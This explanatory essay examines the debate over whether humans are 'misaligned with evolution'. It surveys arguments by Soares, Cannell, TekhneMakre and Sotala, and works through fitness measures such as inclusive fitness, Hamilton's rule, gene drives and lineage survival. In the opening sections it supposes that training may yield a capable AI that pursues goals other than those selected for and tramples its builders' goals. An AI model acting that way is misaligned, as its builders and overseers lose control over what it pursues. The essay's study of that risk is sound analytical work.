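# What counts as genetic fitness, and what a fitness maximiser would do, when humans are judged misaligned with evolution

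## Why the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution needs a baseline

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their builders intend. Researchers often illustrate the difficulty with human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans according to how well their genes spread, but humans care about food, sex, friendship, status and children, and hardly at all about genes. Some researchers conclude that humans are misaligned with evolution. Others consider humans an enormous evolutionary success because billions of them are alive. Since both groups are judging the same species, much of their disagreement must be about how to measure success.

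A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass on to their offspring and that affects how the offspring develop. Many genes exist in several versions, called alleles. Natural selection happens when carriers of one allele leave more surviving offspring than carriers of another, so that the first allele becomes more common with each generation. Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives an example of moths in a sooty city, where birds eat the moths they can see. If 1% of the offspring of light-coloured moths live long enough to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, the fitness of the light allele is 0.01 × 300 = 3. An allele for dark wings raises survival by a third of a percentage point, which brings its fitness to about 4. If the two alleles start out equally common, the dark allele accounts for almost 90% of the population after seven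 generations, without anyone having planned it.

### The argument from evolution

The argument that humans are misaligned with evolution, and that AI systems may go the same way, has four steps:

1. Over many generations natural selection favoured genes that spread, and human brains are a product of that process.
2. Those brains became good enough at abstract reasoning for people to work out what had shaped them, and to see which actions would spread their genes.
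3. People who understand this still pursue other things.
4. So a training process that selects an AI for one thing may produce a capable AI that pursues another, even if the AI understands perfectly well what its training selected for.

The version of the claim that set off the dispute comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022). Soares writes that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could not do either by reasoning about "inclusive genetic fitness" (IGF), the debate's loose name for what natural selection favours. Humans can reason about IGF, but they don't eat or have sex for its sake "even though they now could", and they invent condoms. Soares adds in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not similarly eager to replace their tastes with a calculation about reproduction. He takes this as a warning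 that an AI's abilities will carry over to situations far from its training while its good behaviour will not. He calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn".

The argument that humans are misaligned with evolution is still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents humans as the famous example of a system whose goals differ from what the process that produced it optimised, and cites contraception and the taste for sweet food. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. But these sources use different measures of what evolution optimised for. In the textbook, evolution "optimized" humans for leaving more offspring. Soares refers to inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares refer to propagating DNA, and they expect that parents would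 happily accept a treatment that replaced their children's DNA with some healthier molecule. A child who had received that treatment would still count as offspring but would not add to the amount of DNA propagated.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the last step, arguing that the evolution of human abilities is a poor model for AI training, partly because everything animals learn during their lives disappears when their generation dies. This objection concerns what the human case can teach about machines and leaves open whether the human case is a failure at all.

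### Cannell's reply

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define the human species. On his scale, extinction scores 0, a typical great ape species scores 1, and humans score over 10,000. He considers condoms a detail of the design and thinks critics who dwell on them overlook this score.

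Cannell also argues from the fact that archaeologists have found no ruins left by earlier intelligent species. He reasons that if intelligence tended to turn species away from genetic fitness, some earlier species would have become intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, and we would be finding the remains of, for example, dinosaur cities. This seems to me the weaker half of his case.

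As a commenter under his post pointed out, an empty record is equally consistent with intelligence being rare to begin with. The head count, however, does not depend on the absence of ruins.

Soares and Cannell calculate evolutionary success differently. Any score for evolutionary success needs a *fitness measure*, the quantity being counted, such as gene copies or surviving descendants. Calling the score good or bad also requires a *benchmark*, a second score to compare it with. Together, the measure and the benchmark make a *baseline*. Cannell states that he counts total copies of human genes and compares the total with zero and with the total for an ape. Soares only implies his benchmark, through the word "could".

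TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous commenter, objected to Cannell's post on the grounds that humans obviously fail to maximise the relative frequency of their genes in the next generation, "given the opportunities available to ...". The measure here is an individual's share of the gene pool instead of a species' total, and the benchmark is the best that the same individual could have done. Both claims can be true, because a species can be ten thousand times as numerous as a typical ape species while almost all its members leave fewer copies of their genes than they could have.

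Whether a species counts as successful depends on what is measured, and Cannell is too quick to call the choice of measure a quibble on the grounds that humans do well on any reasonable one. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (tailcalled, 2024) ranks all living things in several ways and finds a different winner each time. By number of individuals it is an ocean bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, with some 10^28 members. By weight it is plants, probably trees, and by energy flow it is algae and grasses. Cannell's comparison with apes still holds, since humans exceed them in both number and total weight.

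The term "IGF" (inclusive genetic fitness), often used in this debate, doesn't settle what counts as fitness. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* complained that the term is used for both an organism's inclusive fitness and an allele's frequency. Cannell answered that he meant the fitness of the genotype that an individual shares with others. He then applied the idea to the whole species. A commenter on tailcalled's post calls this a category mistake, because biologists usually assign fitness to types within a species.

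Part of the argument from evolution needs no baseline. Another commenter on that post reduces it to the claim that a system may fail to want what its training selected for, even when it understands both the training and the target. A few people who know what would spread their genes and don't care to do it are enough to support that claim. Anyone who says that humans are *badly* misaligned, or that the misalignment is too small to matter, is making a claim about size and has to say what would have counted as doing well.

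### The dialogue of October 2023

Cannell and TekhneMakre took the quarrel out of the comments and into a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell put his case in symbols there. Let W be the state of the world, B(W) how well that state satisfies human brains, and E(W) how well it scores on evolutionary fitness. For about 10,000 years people have steered the world mostly by B:

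W[T] = opt(W[0], B)

Yet the world they ended up with, W[T], scores very high on E. Cannell infers that any misalignment between B and E must have had only small effects.

The inference works if the alternative to a large score is a score near zero, but it doesn't establish how much fitness humans passed up. To find that, one would have to subtract E(W[T]) from the score of a world that people had steered by E from the start, and knowing that E(W[T]) is large doesn't determine that world's score.

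Cannell replies that a brain running on about 20 watts would do miserably if it tried to calculate its way to maximum fitness, so a bundle of cruder drives is the best design available. *The evolution argument sucks* similarly suggests that a stronger human reproductive drive in the distant past might well have led to fewer humans in 2026, because people's other interests did so much to make large populations possible. Both points count against comparing humanity with a redesigned species, but they have little bearing on a comparison between one living person and the same person making different choices.

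TekhneMakre presses that smaller comparison. Cannell had said that individual failure proves nothing, since in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. TekhneMakre replied that it matters what "could" means. Many animals that leave no young had no way of leaving any, whereas many childless humans would obviously have had children if they had merely tried. Cannell considers the reason for a failure irrelevant, and treats an early death and a decision against children as just failures of different organs. He is right if the aim is to count copies. But TekhneMakre wants to know what people are trying to do, and a decision against children is considerable evidence about that, while an early death is none.

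Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagree about Elon Musk. Cannell compares him with other people and offers him as someone on track for a very high fitness score who doesn't seem to be consciously aiming at one. TekhneMakre compares him with what he could achieve himself, asking how many sperm donations he could make if he actually tried.

TekhneMakre expects the gap to become plain later, when technology lets people get what they want without reproducing, for instance by uploading (running a mind on a computer instead of a brain). Cannell does not accept forecasts as evidence and calls it circular to argue from a failure that has not happened. TekhneMakre replies that people have already stated their intentions, but adds that today's misalignment is "fuzzier" and "has to be judged against counterfactuals". The counterfactual here is how much fitness a modern human could be getting if they were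 anything like a fitness maximiser.

This is a real concession, because if humans were dying out, nobody would need an imaginary person to show that something had gone wrong. There are billions of humans, so they fall short only relative to someone who would have done better. TekhneMakre barely describes that person, and doesn't specify what they are maximising or whether they are a neighbour with a keener wish for children or someone like the agents in the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, who have sex only to reproduce and give up sweets as soon as sweets harm their prospects. A parent of two does well compared with someone who has no children, about as well as a neighbour with two, and very badly compared with a man who has spent twenty years donating sperm.

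### If evolution wants nothing

Saying that humans fall short suggests that somebody set a target. Another reader of the dialogue objected that nobody did. The reader argued that things that copy themselves become more numerous and that natural selection carries on whatever people decide, so "we can never be misaligned with it".

TekhneMakre came to accept much of this during the dialogue. TekhneMakre grants that evolution pushes the world into unusual states, but argues that a computer program that searches for fast chip layouts does too, and the program has no goal for what happens to the world afterwards. TekhneMakre reserves the term "agent-utility function" for goals about the long-run future that guide a planner, and denies that evolution has one. Cannell continued to disagree, arguing that the direction in which a process moves a population is its utility function, and that for genetic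 evolution this direction is fitness. By this point the two agreed that evolution optimises and differed mainly over how much the word "utility" should imply.

TekhneMakre salvaged a distinction between two kinds of misalignment. *Selection-misalignment* occurs when a process selects strongly for X but produces an agent that pursues something else; the process need not have goals. *Values-misalignment* occurs when one agent makes another, and the second tramples the goals of the first. Humans can be selection-misaligned with evolution but not values-misaligned with it, because evolution is not an agent with goals. The people who build an AI do have goals, so an AI could be misaligned in both ways at once, but human evolution is a precedent only for selection-misalignment.

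The definition still needs an X, and Sotala doubts that genetic fitness can be it. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets the palest ones mate. In Sotala's worked example, the allele for light wings ends up with a fitness of 45 and the allele for dark wings with 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder selected for paleness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. In nature the favoured trait keeps changing, from light wings to dark when soot covers the trees and back when the air clears. If X stands for the traits that selection favoured in humans, such as caring for one's children or sexual jealousy, people mostly still pursue X, and the misalignment shrinks or disappears.

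One respondent to Sotala concedes that "IGF is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but maintains that natural selection is still a reasonable analogy. Both can be right, because Sotala's point is an objection to treating fitness as a target, not to using it as a measurement. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each measures the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

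To set a baseline, one can pick a quantity connected with the spread of genes and ask how much of it a person would have achieved by choosing every action for its sake. If the person actually achieved much less, that is evidence that the quantity does not govern what they do. Similarly, someone who takes four times as long as a runner to cross a park has not failed at anything, but was probably not running. This comparison does not assume that evolution wants anything, but whoever makes it has to choose the quantity and defend that choice.

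Genetic fitness has three main candidate definitions. *Gene copies* are the copies of a person's alleles in later generations, including those passed on by relatives. *Lineage survival* means having at least one living descendant at some distant date. The *spread of DNA* is the number of existing copies of a person's DNA sequence, whether or not they are in people.

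## Inclusive fitness and gene copies

Counting children is the simplest way to measure gene copies. Each child gets half its genes from each parent, so two children carry as many copies of one parent's genes as a clone of that parent would. Biologists usually count only offspring who reach adulthood, because a child who dies young passes on no genes.

How many children someone has depends partly on luck. Suppose two brothers both plan on three children, and a falling tree kills one at twenty-five. His offspring number is 0 and his brother's is 3, although they made the same choices. *Expected offspring number* removes this luck by averaging the number of children a person would have if the same life, with the same choices, could run many times. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) draws a similar distinction between the reproductive success a researcher can measure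 in an individual and the success that individual tended towards in its circumstances.

Cannell treated an early death and a decision against children as equivalent failures, and they are if one counts actual offspring. But the expected number of offspring was close to three for the brother killed by the falling tree, and is close to zero for someone who has decided to stay childless. A comparison with an imagined fitness maximiser should use expected numbers, because the maximiser can control its actions but not accidents like a falling tree.

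### Hamilton's rule

An allele can also spread if its carriers help their relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out when such help pays. Biologists now write his result as Hamilton's rule, which states that an allele for helping spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the relative gains. The relatedness r is the fraction of the relative's genes that are copies of the helper's, inherited from common ancestors. It is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. If a woman forgoes one child and her sister has three more as a result, then rb = 1.5 and c = 1, and an allele for that kind of help spreads. If the sister has only two more, the allele breaks even, and if she has one more, it declines.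 An animal in Hamilton's model would never give its life for a single relative, but it would do so to save more than two brothers or eight first cousins.

Hamilton thought parenthood was special only because the relationship is close and because parents mostly give help and children mostly receive it, though some readers will feel that only one's own children should count towards fitness. Dawkins (1979) was amused by geneticists who accepted the old theory of parental care but distrusted the new theory of help for siblings, since any flaw in the second would also be a flaw in the first.

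### Scoring three people

Hamilton's rule tests a single kind of behaviour. *Inclusive fitness* uses the same reasoning to calculate a score. The score is the number of offspring a person has, minus those owed to other people's help, plus the person's effect on each relative's number of offspring, multiplied by their relatedness, r.

| Person | Own offspring | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of two, with no unusual help | 2 | 2 |
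| Childless aunt whose help adds two nieces | 0 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| Her sister, who has four children, two of them thanks to the aunt | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Sperm donor with 100 children | 100 | 100 |

Whether the aunt's score of 1 is a good result depends on what else she could have done. If she could have had two children of her own instead, she achieved half of what was possible, and by Hamilton's rule an allele for her behaviour would decline. If she was infertile, she gave up no offspring by helping, so any extra niece was a gain.

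The donor seems to owe his hundred children to other people's help, since others carried and raised them all. Hamilton wrote of removing everything due to the social environment, which would leave the donor with very little fitness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* gives a narrower reading, in which one removes only unusual help, of the sort a person receives because relatives nearby carry the same rare alleles, and keeps help that is available to everyone. A recipient would have looked after any donor's child equally well, so on this reading all hundred children still count towards his fitness.

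The subtraction in the sister's row is easy to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology*, for example, simplify inclusive fitness to a person's own offspring plus the offspring of kin, weighted by relatedness. By that formula, a childless woman whose five siblings have three children each scores 7.5, nearly four times as much as the parent of two, even if she has never helped her siblings. Her inclusive fitness is actually 0 unless her siblings have more children because of her. Grafen (1982), in *How not to measure inclusive fitness*, warned biologists against such sums because they count each child for its parents and again, at half weight, for every aunt and uncle, whether or not they helped.

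Specialists have made the same mistake, in a dispute over whether young birds should beg for more food if their parents are likely to separate. One side argued that they should, because future siblings would then be only half as closely related to them. The other side answered that this would be cancelled out by there being twice as many siblings, since each parent would raise a separate brood. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* rejects this answer, because the calculation should include only siblings who exist as a result of the begging, not those who would have hatched anyway.

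### Why a stranger's child scores nothing

Any two people have the same DNA at about 99.9% of positions, so it may seem odd to give a niece a weight of one half and a stranger's child a weight of zero.

Relatedness measures how much *more* likely than average someone is to carry a given allele. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* sets an individual's relatedness to itself at 1 and its relatedness to a random member of the population at 0. For simplicity, suppose people carry one copy of each gene, inherited from one parent or the other. Maria carries an allele that makes up 20% of the gene pool, so a stranger has a 20% chance of carrying it. Her brother has a 50% chance of having inherited the same copy she did. If he didn't, he still has a 20% chance of carrying the allele, so his overall chance is 60%. That is 40 percentage points above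 the stranger's chance, while Maria's 100% is 80 points above it, so her brother's relatedness to her is 40/80, or one half.

If the allele instead makes up 99% of the pool, the stranger's chance is 99%, the brother's is 99.5% and Maria's is 100%. The brother's chance is now only half a percentage point above the stranger's, and Maria's is one point above it, but the ratio of those two gaps is still one half.

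Hamilton's equations make the same separation. He divides every effect that an individual has on another into an effect on the genes the two share through recent common ancestors and an effect on the other's remaining genes, which enter the next generation "in the ratio in which the gene-pool already possesses them". He calls the second part the diluting effect. It changes how fast allele frequencies move but not in which direction.

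If everybody carries an allele, its share of the human gene pool stays at 100% whatever anyone does, so it doesn't affect comparisons of relative share. Cannell counts copies of the genes that define the human species, and the share is fixed for any of these that every human has, so he and TekhneMakre are mostly talking about different genes.

Which gene copies count also affects what a fitness maximiser would do. If every matching stretch of DNA counts, a stranger's child is worth almost as much as one's own, and a maximiser would do better to persuade a million couples to have another baby than to donate sperm. Suppose a man's donated sperm produces a hundred children, and the clinic would otherwise have used another man's. His donation doesn't change the size of the population or the total number of human genes, but it greatly increases his share of the gene pool, because a hundred children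 carry his alleles instead of the other man's.

### Total copies and relative share

In a population of constant size, an allele that gains copies must also gain share, so relative fitness is just absolute fitness in different units, as a commenter on *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* points out. The two measures can diverge when the population grows or shrinks. In a growing population, for example, an allele can gain copies while its share falls.

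TekhneMakre gave an example of this in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Carriers of an allele A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. A second allele, B, does the opposite, making its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers but helping the whole species reproduce. TekhneMakre claims that A takes over even if the species dies out as a result, while B disappears.

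To put numbers on it, let carriers of A leave 1.1 offspring each and everyone else 1.0, and let p be A's share of the population. Then multiply everyone's output by (1 − 0.2p), so that the more common A becomes, the worse everybody does. The odds of A are the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers, and over one generation they change by

1.1(1 − 0.2p) / 1.0(1 − 0.2p) = 1.1

The damage cancels, because it falls equally on carriers and non-carriers. A's odds go up by 10% a generation however much harm it does. The size of the population, meanwhile, changes by a factor of

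(1 + 0.1p)(1 − 0.2p)

This is below 1 as soon as A exists, and it approaches 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 as A takes over. Starting with a million organisms, a tenth of them carriers, and one copy of the gene in each:

| Generation | Population | A's share | Copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 856,000 | 22% | 192,000 |
| 20 | 612,000 | 43% | 262,000 |
| 30 | 333,000 | 66% | 219,000 |
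| 40 | 136,000 | 83% | 113,000 |

For about twenty generations, A does well on both measures. Once its share passes 45%, the number of copies of A starts to fall, but selection still favours it. Anyone who thinks natural selection works towards more copies has to explain why it keeps favouring A after that point.

Something similar can happen in the wild. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala uses a textbook example of bushes that bear a lot of fruit. Some evolve trunks, overshadow their neighbours and take their water. The trunked kind spreads until only trees are left, all shading one another and putting into wood the resources that once went into fruit, so they have fewer offspring than the bushes had. Hamilton accepted that very selfish mutations can spread, but thought their effects must weaken as they become common, since otherwise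 the population would collapse.

### Gene drives

Some populations do collapse. A *gene drive* is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring, and it can spread even if it harms its carriers. House mice carry a natural gene drive called the t haplotype, though one commenter on Sotala's essay doubted that ordinary mutation could produce a gene drive. A male with one copy passes it to roughly nine in ten of his young, but in many strains mice with two copies die before birth. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London introduced an engineered drive into caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. It made females with two copies sterile, reached every mosquito within eleven generations, and wiped the populations out.

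The drive had a perfect relative share up to the last generation, after which there was no gene pool left. A commenter under Cannell's post thinks this ruins relative share as a measure, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten and was present in all ten survivors would get the highest possible score. I think this is a good reason not to call relative share "success", but it gives little reason to doubt that selection favours alleles whose share is rising, since the drive kept spreading until the mosquitoes died out.

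Cannell replies to the two-gene example that selection also works on larger units. A population ruined by a selfish gene is outcompeted by populations without it, and he points to the many defences that genomes have against parasitic DNA. Another commenter notes that some of these defences can evolve without competition between groups, since any gene that does not spread with the selfish gene benefits from suppressing it. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between species happens but considers it far weaker than selection within a gene pool. Nobody in the exchange offers a measurement of their relative strength, but selection between groups requires groups to die out or be replaced, which takes much longer than the births and deaths of individuals. TekhneMakre is therefore probably right that selection within a gene pool did more to shape human brains.

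### Scoring humanity

Cannell's verdict on humanity holds if fitness is measured by total gene copies. He puts the human population at over 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. With about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, that is true if such a species has fewer than about 830,000 members, and no other living great ape species has more than a few hundred thousand. Part of the gap is due to human damage to the other apes' forests, which makes them a rather low standard for comparison, but humans would also meet a much higher one.

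It is less clear how much human motives contributed to the spread of human genes. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* proposes measuring success by total body mass, and observes that cattle then outrank humans because people breed them for food. Cattle genes have spread very widely, though what cattle want had almost nothing to do with it. A large number of copies is therefore not enough to show that the carriers' own goals promoted them. Human goals did matter, since people built the farms and hospitals that keep billions alive, but most of them did so to eat and avoid illness rather than to spread their genes.

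A large total also doesn't make humans the winners of evolution. The three rankings by tailcalled, which use headcount, weight and energy flow, have different winners because each measure favours a different way of living. Headcount favours small organisms, since a tree and a bacterium each count as one. Weight favours organisms that build up a large body and keep it, as trees do. Energy flow favours the plants at the bottom of the food chain, because much of the energy is lost each time one creature eats another. Cannell could answer that humans only need to do well, not come first, and that is enough for his purpose. By his standard, a species fails if it goes extinct, for example by becoming too clever to reproduce, and humans have not gone extinct.

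TekhneMakre suspects that Cannell has picked an extreme result of a huge search and then declared it to be what the search was for. If the goal is chosen that way, nothing can ever count as misaligned. The objection is a little unfair, since Cannell does describe what failure would look like. But every species alive today has avoided extinction, whatever its members want, so passing his test is very little evidence about human goals.

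Relative share can rank people or alleles, and it can show which groups within humanity are gaining on others, but it can't score humanity as a whole. The shares of all the alleles at one place in the genome always add up to 100%, so whatever some people's alleles gain, other people's lose. Pooling humans with chimpanzees doesn't solve this, because the two don't interbreed and an allele in one species does not replace its rival in the other. A commenter writing in 2023 put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, against the 2.1 usually quoted for a stable population, with many rich countries well below 2.1. Humanity is still growing by total copies, but relative share measures only how much people with large families are gaining on people with small ones.

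The total number of gene copies can show whether the species has failed outright. But TekhneMakre asks whether a living person is doing anything like maximising genetic fitness. That question is about individuals, so the natural measure is inclusive fitness, which tracks a person's effect on the relative share of their alleles.

### Is fitness what selection selects for?

Sotala's objection that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target applies to both measures. Working through the numbers in his example of the breeder who likes pale moths shows where fitness comes from.

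The breeder has 100 moths. Each has two copies of a colour gene, which may be light or dark. There are 36 moths with two light copies, 48 with one of each and 16 with two dark ones, so light alleles make up 60% of the pool. The breeder lets all of the first group mate, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If every moth that mates contributes 100 copies to the next generation, then:

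- light alleles go from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45;
- dark alleles go from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5;
- the light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

The two fitness values are a by-product of the breeder's preference for pale wings. If the breeder had preferred dark wings, the dark allele would have had the higher value. The calculation is the same if birds choose instead of a breeder. Sotala concludes that it is more informative to say that evolution selected moths for the colour that suited their surroundings than to say that it selected them for fitness.

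Sotala's other point, that selection can reverse direction, applies to bacteria as well as moths. Some bacteria make a toxin together with its antidote and kill off their neighbours. When only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection disfavours it. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. When no bacteria have the antidote any more, making the toxin is advantageous again.

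The best reply came from a commenter who accepts nearly all of these facts. A breeder starts with a preference for a colour, and reproductive success follows from it. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps animals survive, as dark colouring did for moths when soot darkened the trees, so traits are not "drawn from a hat". Survival and reproduction remain the criterion each time the favoured colour reverses, so it makes more sense to say that selection in the wild is for them. I find this convincing as an account of what the cases have in common, though it doesn't mean that brains should contain a wish for fitness.

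The commenter compares evolution to the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training may stop working later, but the program is learning to win throughout. Sotala answers that the toxin case is more like rewarding a program for winning until it wins consistently, and then rewarding it for losing. He adds that training pushed AlphaGo steadily towards one kind of final position, whereas evolution never gave people surviving offspring as their only goal. It gave them many desires, including for sex, children, their children's safety and art, and the weight of each depends on circumstances.

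On this view, contraception is much weaker evidence than it seems that modern humans have broken with their ancestors' motives. Sotala cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. People limited their families long before the condom, and most still want children. In a 2022 survey, 22% neither had children nor wanted any. He thinks the same drives still operate and modern life has only changed their relative strength.

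Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, objects that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a physically demanding and dangerous pregnancy. This is why contraception has had such large effects wherever it has been introduced. Another commenter adds that foragers had enough children to replace themselves, unlike people in many rich countries today. Both points are about results rather than the motives Sotala discusses. People's drives may be unchanged even though the effect of those drives on gene copies has changed a great deal.

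Sotala eventually distinguished two claims that he thought people were conflating. He accepts the weaker claim, that a drive can persist after its effects have changed, but rejects the stronger one, that humans now do something completely divorced from what evolution selected them for. His opponent replied that the argument had only ever needed the weaker claim. The weaker claim is also enough for a comparison with an imagined maximiser.

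### When organisms behave as if they maximised

Animals may behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness even if fitness is not a goal inside the brain. Hamilton expected them to do so under the conditions of his model, and proved part of this. When individuals only ever benefit their neighbours, the population's average inclusive fitness rises in every generation. When they can also harm them, each generation's change is still in a direction that increases the average, but it can go past the maximum and leave the average lower than before.

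*Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* states that natural selection increases inclusive fitness "under some assumptions". Hamilton assumes that organisms breed once and then die, that selection is slow and, for most of his argument, that mating is random. Effects on offspring must also be additive. Suppose that two aunts together rescue a niece whom neither could have rescued alone. If each aunt gets credit for the difference she made, each gets credit for the whole niece, and the niece is counted twice.

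Theorists also disagree about what inclusive fitness is a property of. *The inclusive fitness controversy* treats it as a property of an individual organism, as Hamilton's verbal definition suggests, but reports that Queller assigns it to a trait or strategy and that Akçay and van Cleve assign it to a lineage. Hamilton's equations used averages over all individuals with the same genotype, but he still thought the individual version was useful for asking whether a behaviour was in an animal's genetic interest. The debate over whether humans are misaligned with evolution needs to use it in the same way.

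His result is also narrower than the phrase "as if maximising" may suggest. In his model, an organism's genotype strictly determines its behaviour, and selection has acted on the genotypes for many generations. He was describing evolved habits, such as a bird's alarm call, which puts the caller at slight risk and saves a neighbour from a larger one. Sperm banks have existed for only a few human generations, so the model gives no reason to expect men to have evolved an urge to visit them.

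## Lineage survival

Fruit flies that carry a gene called *grandchildless* have more offspring than other flies, but those offspring are sterile. Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, uses the gene to show that an animal can have high fitness over one generation and no descendants after two. Lineage survival is a much longer-term measure, based only on whether a person has any descendants left.

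### Fitness over the long run

In 1953 the geneticist John Thoday defined the fitness of a "unit of evolution" as the probability that it will still have descendants after a suitably long time, such as 100 million years. He wanted the definition for a theory of biological progress, not to replace the usual ones. He did not apply it to individuals in species that reproduce sexually. A person's descendants need mates, so their survival depends on the survival of other people's descendants. His unit was therefore the whole group of contemporaries who will one day have descendants in common. Comparing a person with an imagined maximiser requires scoring that person alone, which stretches his definition.

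Thoday's measure of fitness, the probability of survival, ignores how many descendants a unit leaves. Kimbrough compares a unit that is certain to have one descendant after 100 million years with another that is certain to have ten billion. The two are equally fit in Thoday's sense, but the second is far fitter when fitness is measured by gene copies.

Biologists found the idea interesting but mostly did not adopt it. Waddington objected that the next generation determines what evolution does now, and that on Thoday's definition a change of climate could alter an animal's fitness years after its death. Kimbrough has a good answer to the second objection. Fitness on this definition is a probability that depends on the state of the world at the time, and later events don't change it, just as drawing a royal flush doesn't change the odds of drawing one. A unit with a fitness of 0.97 still had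 that fitness even if an earthquake kills all its descendants a million years later. By the same reasoning, a line that has lasted 100 million years may have had low fitness and been lucky.

Dobzhansky and Ayala complained that nobody could ever measure such a probability. A fitness maximiser would have the same trouble, since it would have to compare actions by their effects on the very distant future. It could still rank many actions, because having no children, for example, is plainly worse for the survival of one's line than having three, however the climate changes.

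William Cooper (1984) avoided choosing a date by defining fitness as the expected time until a line dies out. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) that long-term fitness makes sense but doesn't replace short-term fitness. If a trait spreads for a hundred generations and then disappears, its early advantage explains the spread, and a single long-term figure would hide that. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey (2013) preferred a long-run measure. They consider all the ways the population descended from an organism might develop, and average its long-run growth rate over them. Their measure covers as long a period as Thoday's but depends on the number of descendants.

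Populations grow by multiplication, which is one reason to look beyond the next generation. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a forthcoming philosophy article, discusses a standard example. Organisms of type A always leave two offspring each. Organisms of type B all leave one in a bad generation and all leave three in a good one, so they also average two. After ten generations, a single A has 1,024 descendants, while a single B that has had five good and five bad generations has 243. The article argues that philosophers who used to conclude that variance lowers fitness were comparing the wrong averages, since a multiplying population grows at the geometric mean, which is 2 for A and about 1.7 for B.

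In a more extreme example, everyone in the line leaves no offspring in a bad generation and four in a good one, which still averages two. The line has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten generations, but if it does it will have more than a million members, so the expected number of descendants is still 1,024. Someone who maximised expected gene copies would be indifferent between this gamble and a steady two offspring, while someone who maximised lineage survival would refuse the gamble.

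The gamble is so bad because everyone in the line has bad luck at the same time. If each member's luck were independent, a line with a few dozen members would be almost safe.

### How many children are enough

In the 1870s, Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied the mathematics of how family lines die out, because they wanted to know why surnames disappear. In their model, called a *branching process*, each member of a line has a random number of children, independently of the others.

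Suppose that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution (a standard pattern for counts of independent chance events) with a mean of 1.1. Let q be the probability that the line started by one child eventually dies out. This happens if the child has no children, or if it has some and all of their lines die out. If it has n children, the chance that all n lines fail is q^n. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

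q = e^(1.1(q − 1))

The solution is q ≈ 0.82. A person with k children loses every line with probability q^k.

| Children | Chance that every line dies out | What one more child adds to the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 15 percentage points |
| 2 | 68% | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 100 | 4 in a billion | less than 1 in a billion |

For gene copies the hundred-and-first child is worth as much as the first. For lineage survival it is worth almost nothing.

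A mean of 1.1 suits lines that run through one sex only, from mother to daughter or from father to son, in a slowly growing population. If all descendants count, the mean in a stable population is 2, because every child has two parents. One child's line then has a probability of about 0.20 of dying out, and the probability that ten children's lines all die out is about 1 in 8 million. The benefit of extra children therefore becomes negligible even sooner. If the mean stays at 1 or below, however, every line eventually dies out, and extra children only delay it.

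Real lines die out more often than lines in the model. Kolk and Skirbekk (2022) followed the families of 5,850 people born between 1885 and 1899 in the Skellefteå region of northern Sweden. By 2007, 48% of them had no living descendants. With a Poisson distribution and a mean of 2, only about 19% would have lost their line by the time of their great-grandchildren. Real family sizes vary more than that, because some people die young or never have children while others have very many. But lines that reached the grandchildren almost always reached the great-grandchildren, which fits the model in that the risk of dying out is greatest at the start. Science Norway's *More than half of us may end up without descendants* extends the result to most people now living in Norway and Sweden, but this forecast depends on how many children people have from now on.

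The model also assumes that lines fail independently. But a war or an epidemic can end many lines at once, particularly if their members all live in one town or are clones vulnerable to the same disease. Human extinction would end all of them. A maximiser of lineage survival would therefore scatter its children and, at some point, stop having more and work on preventing human extinction.

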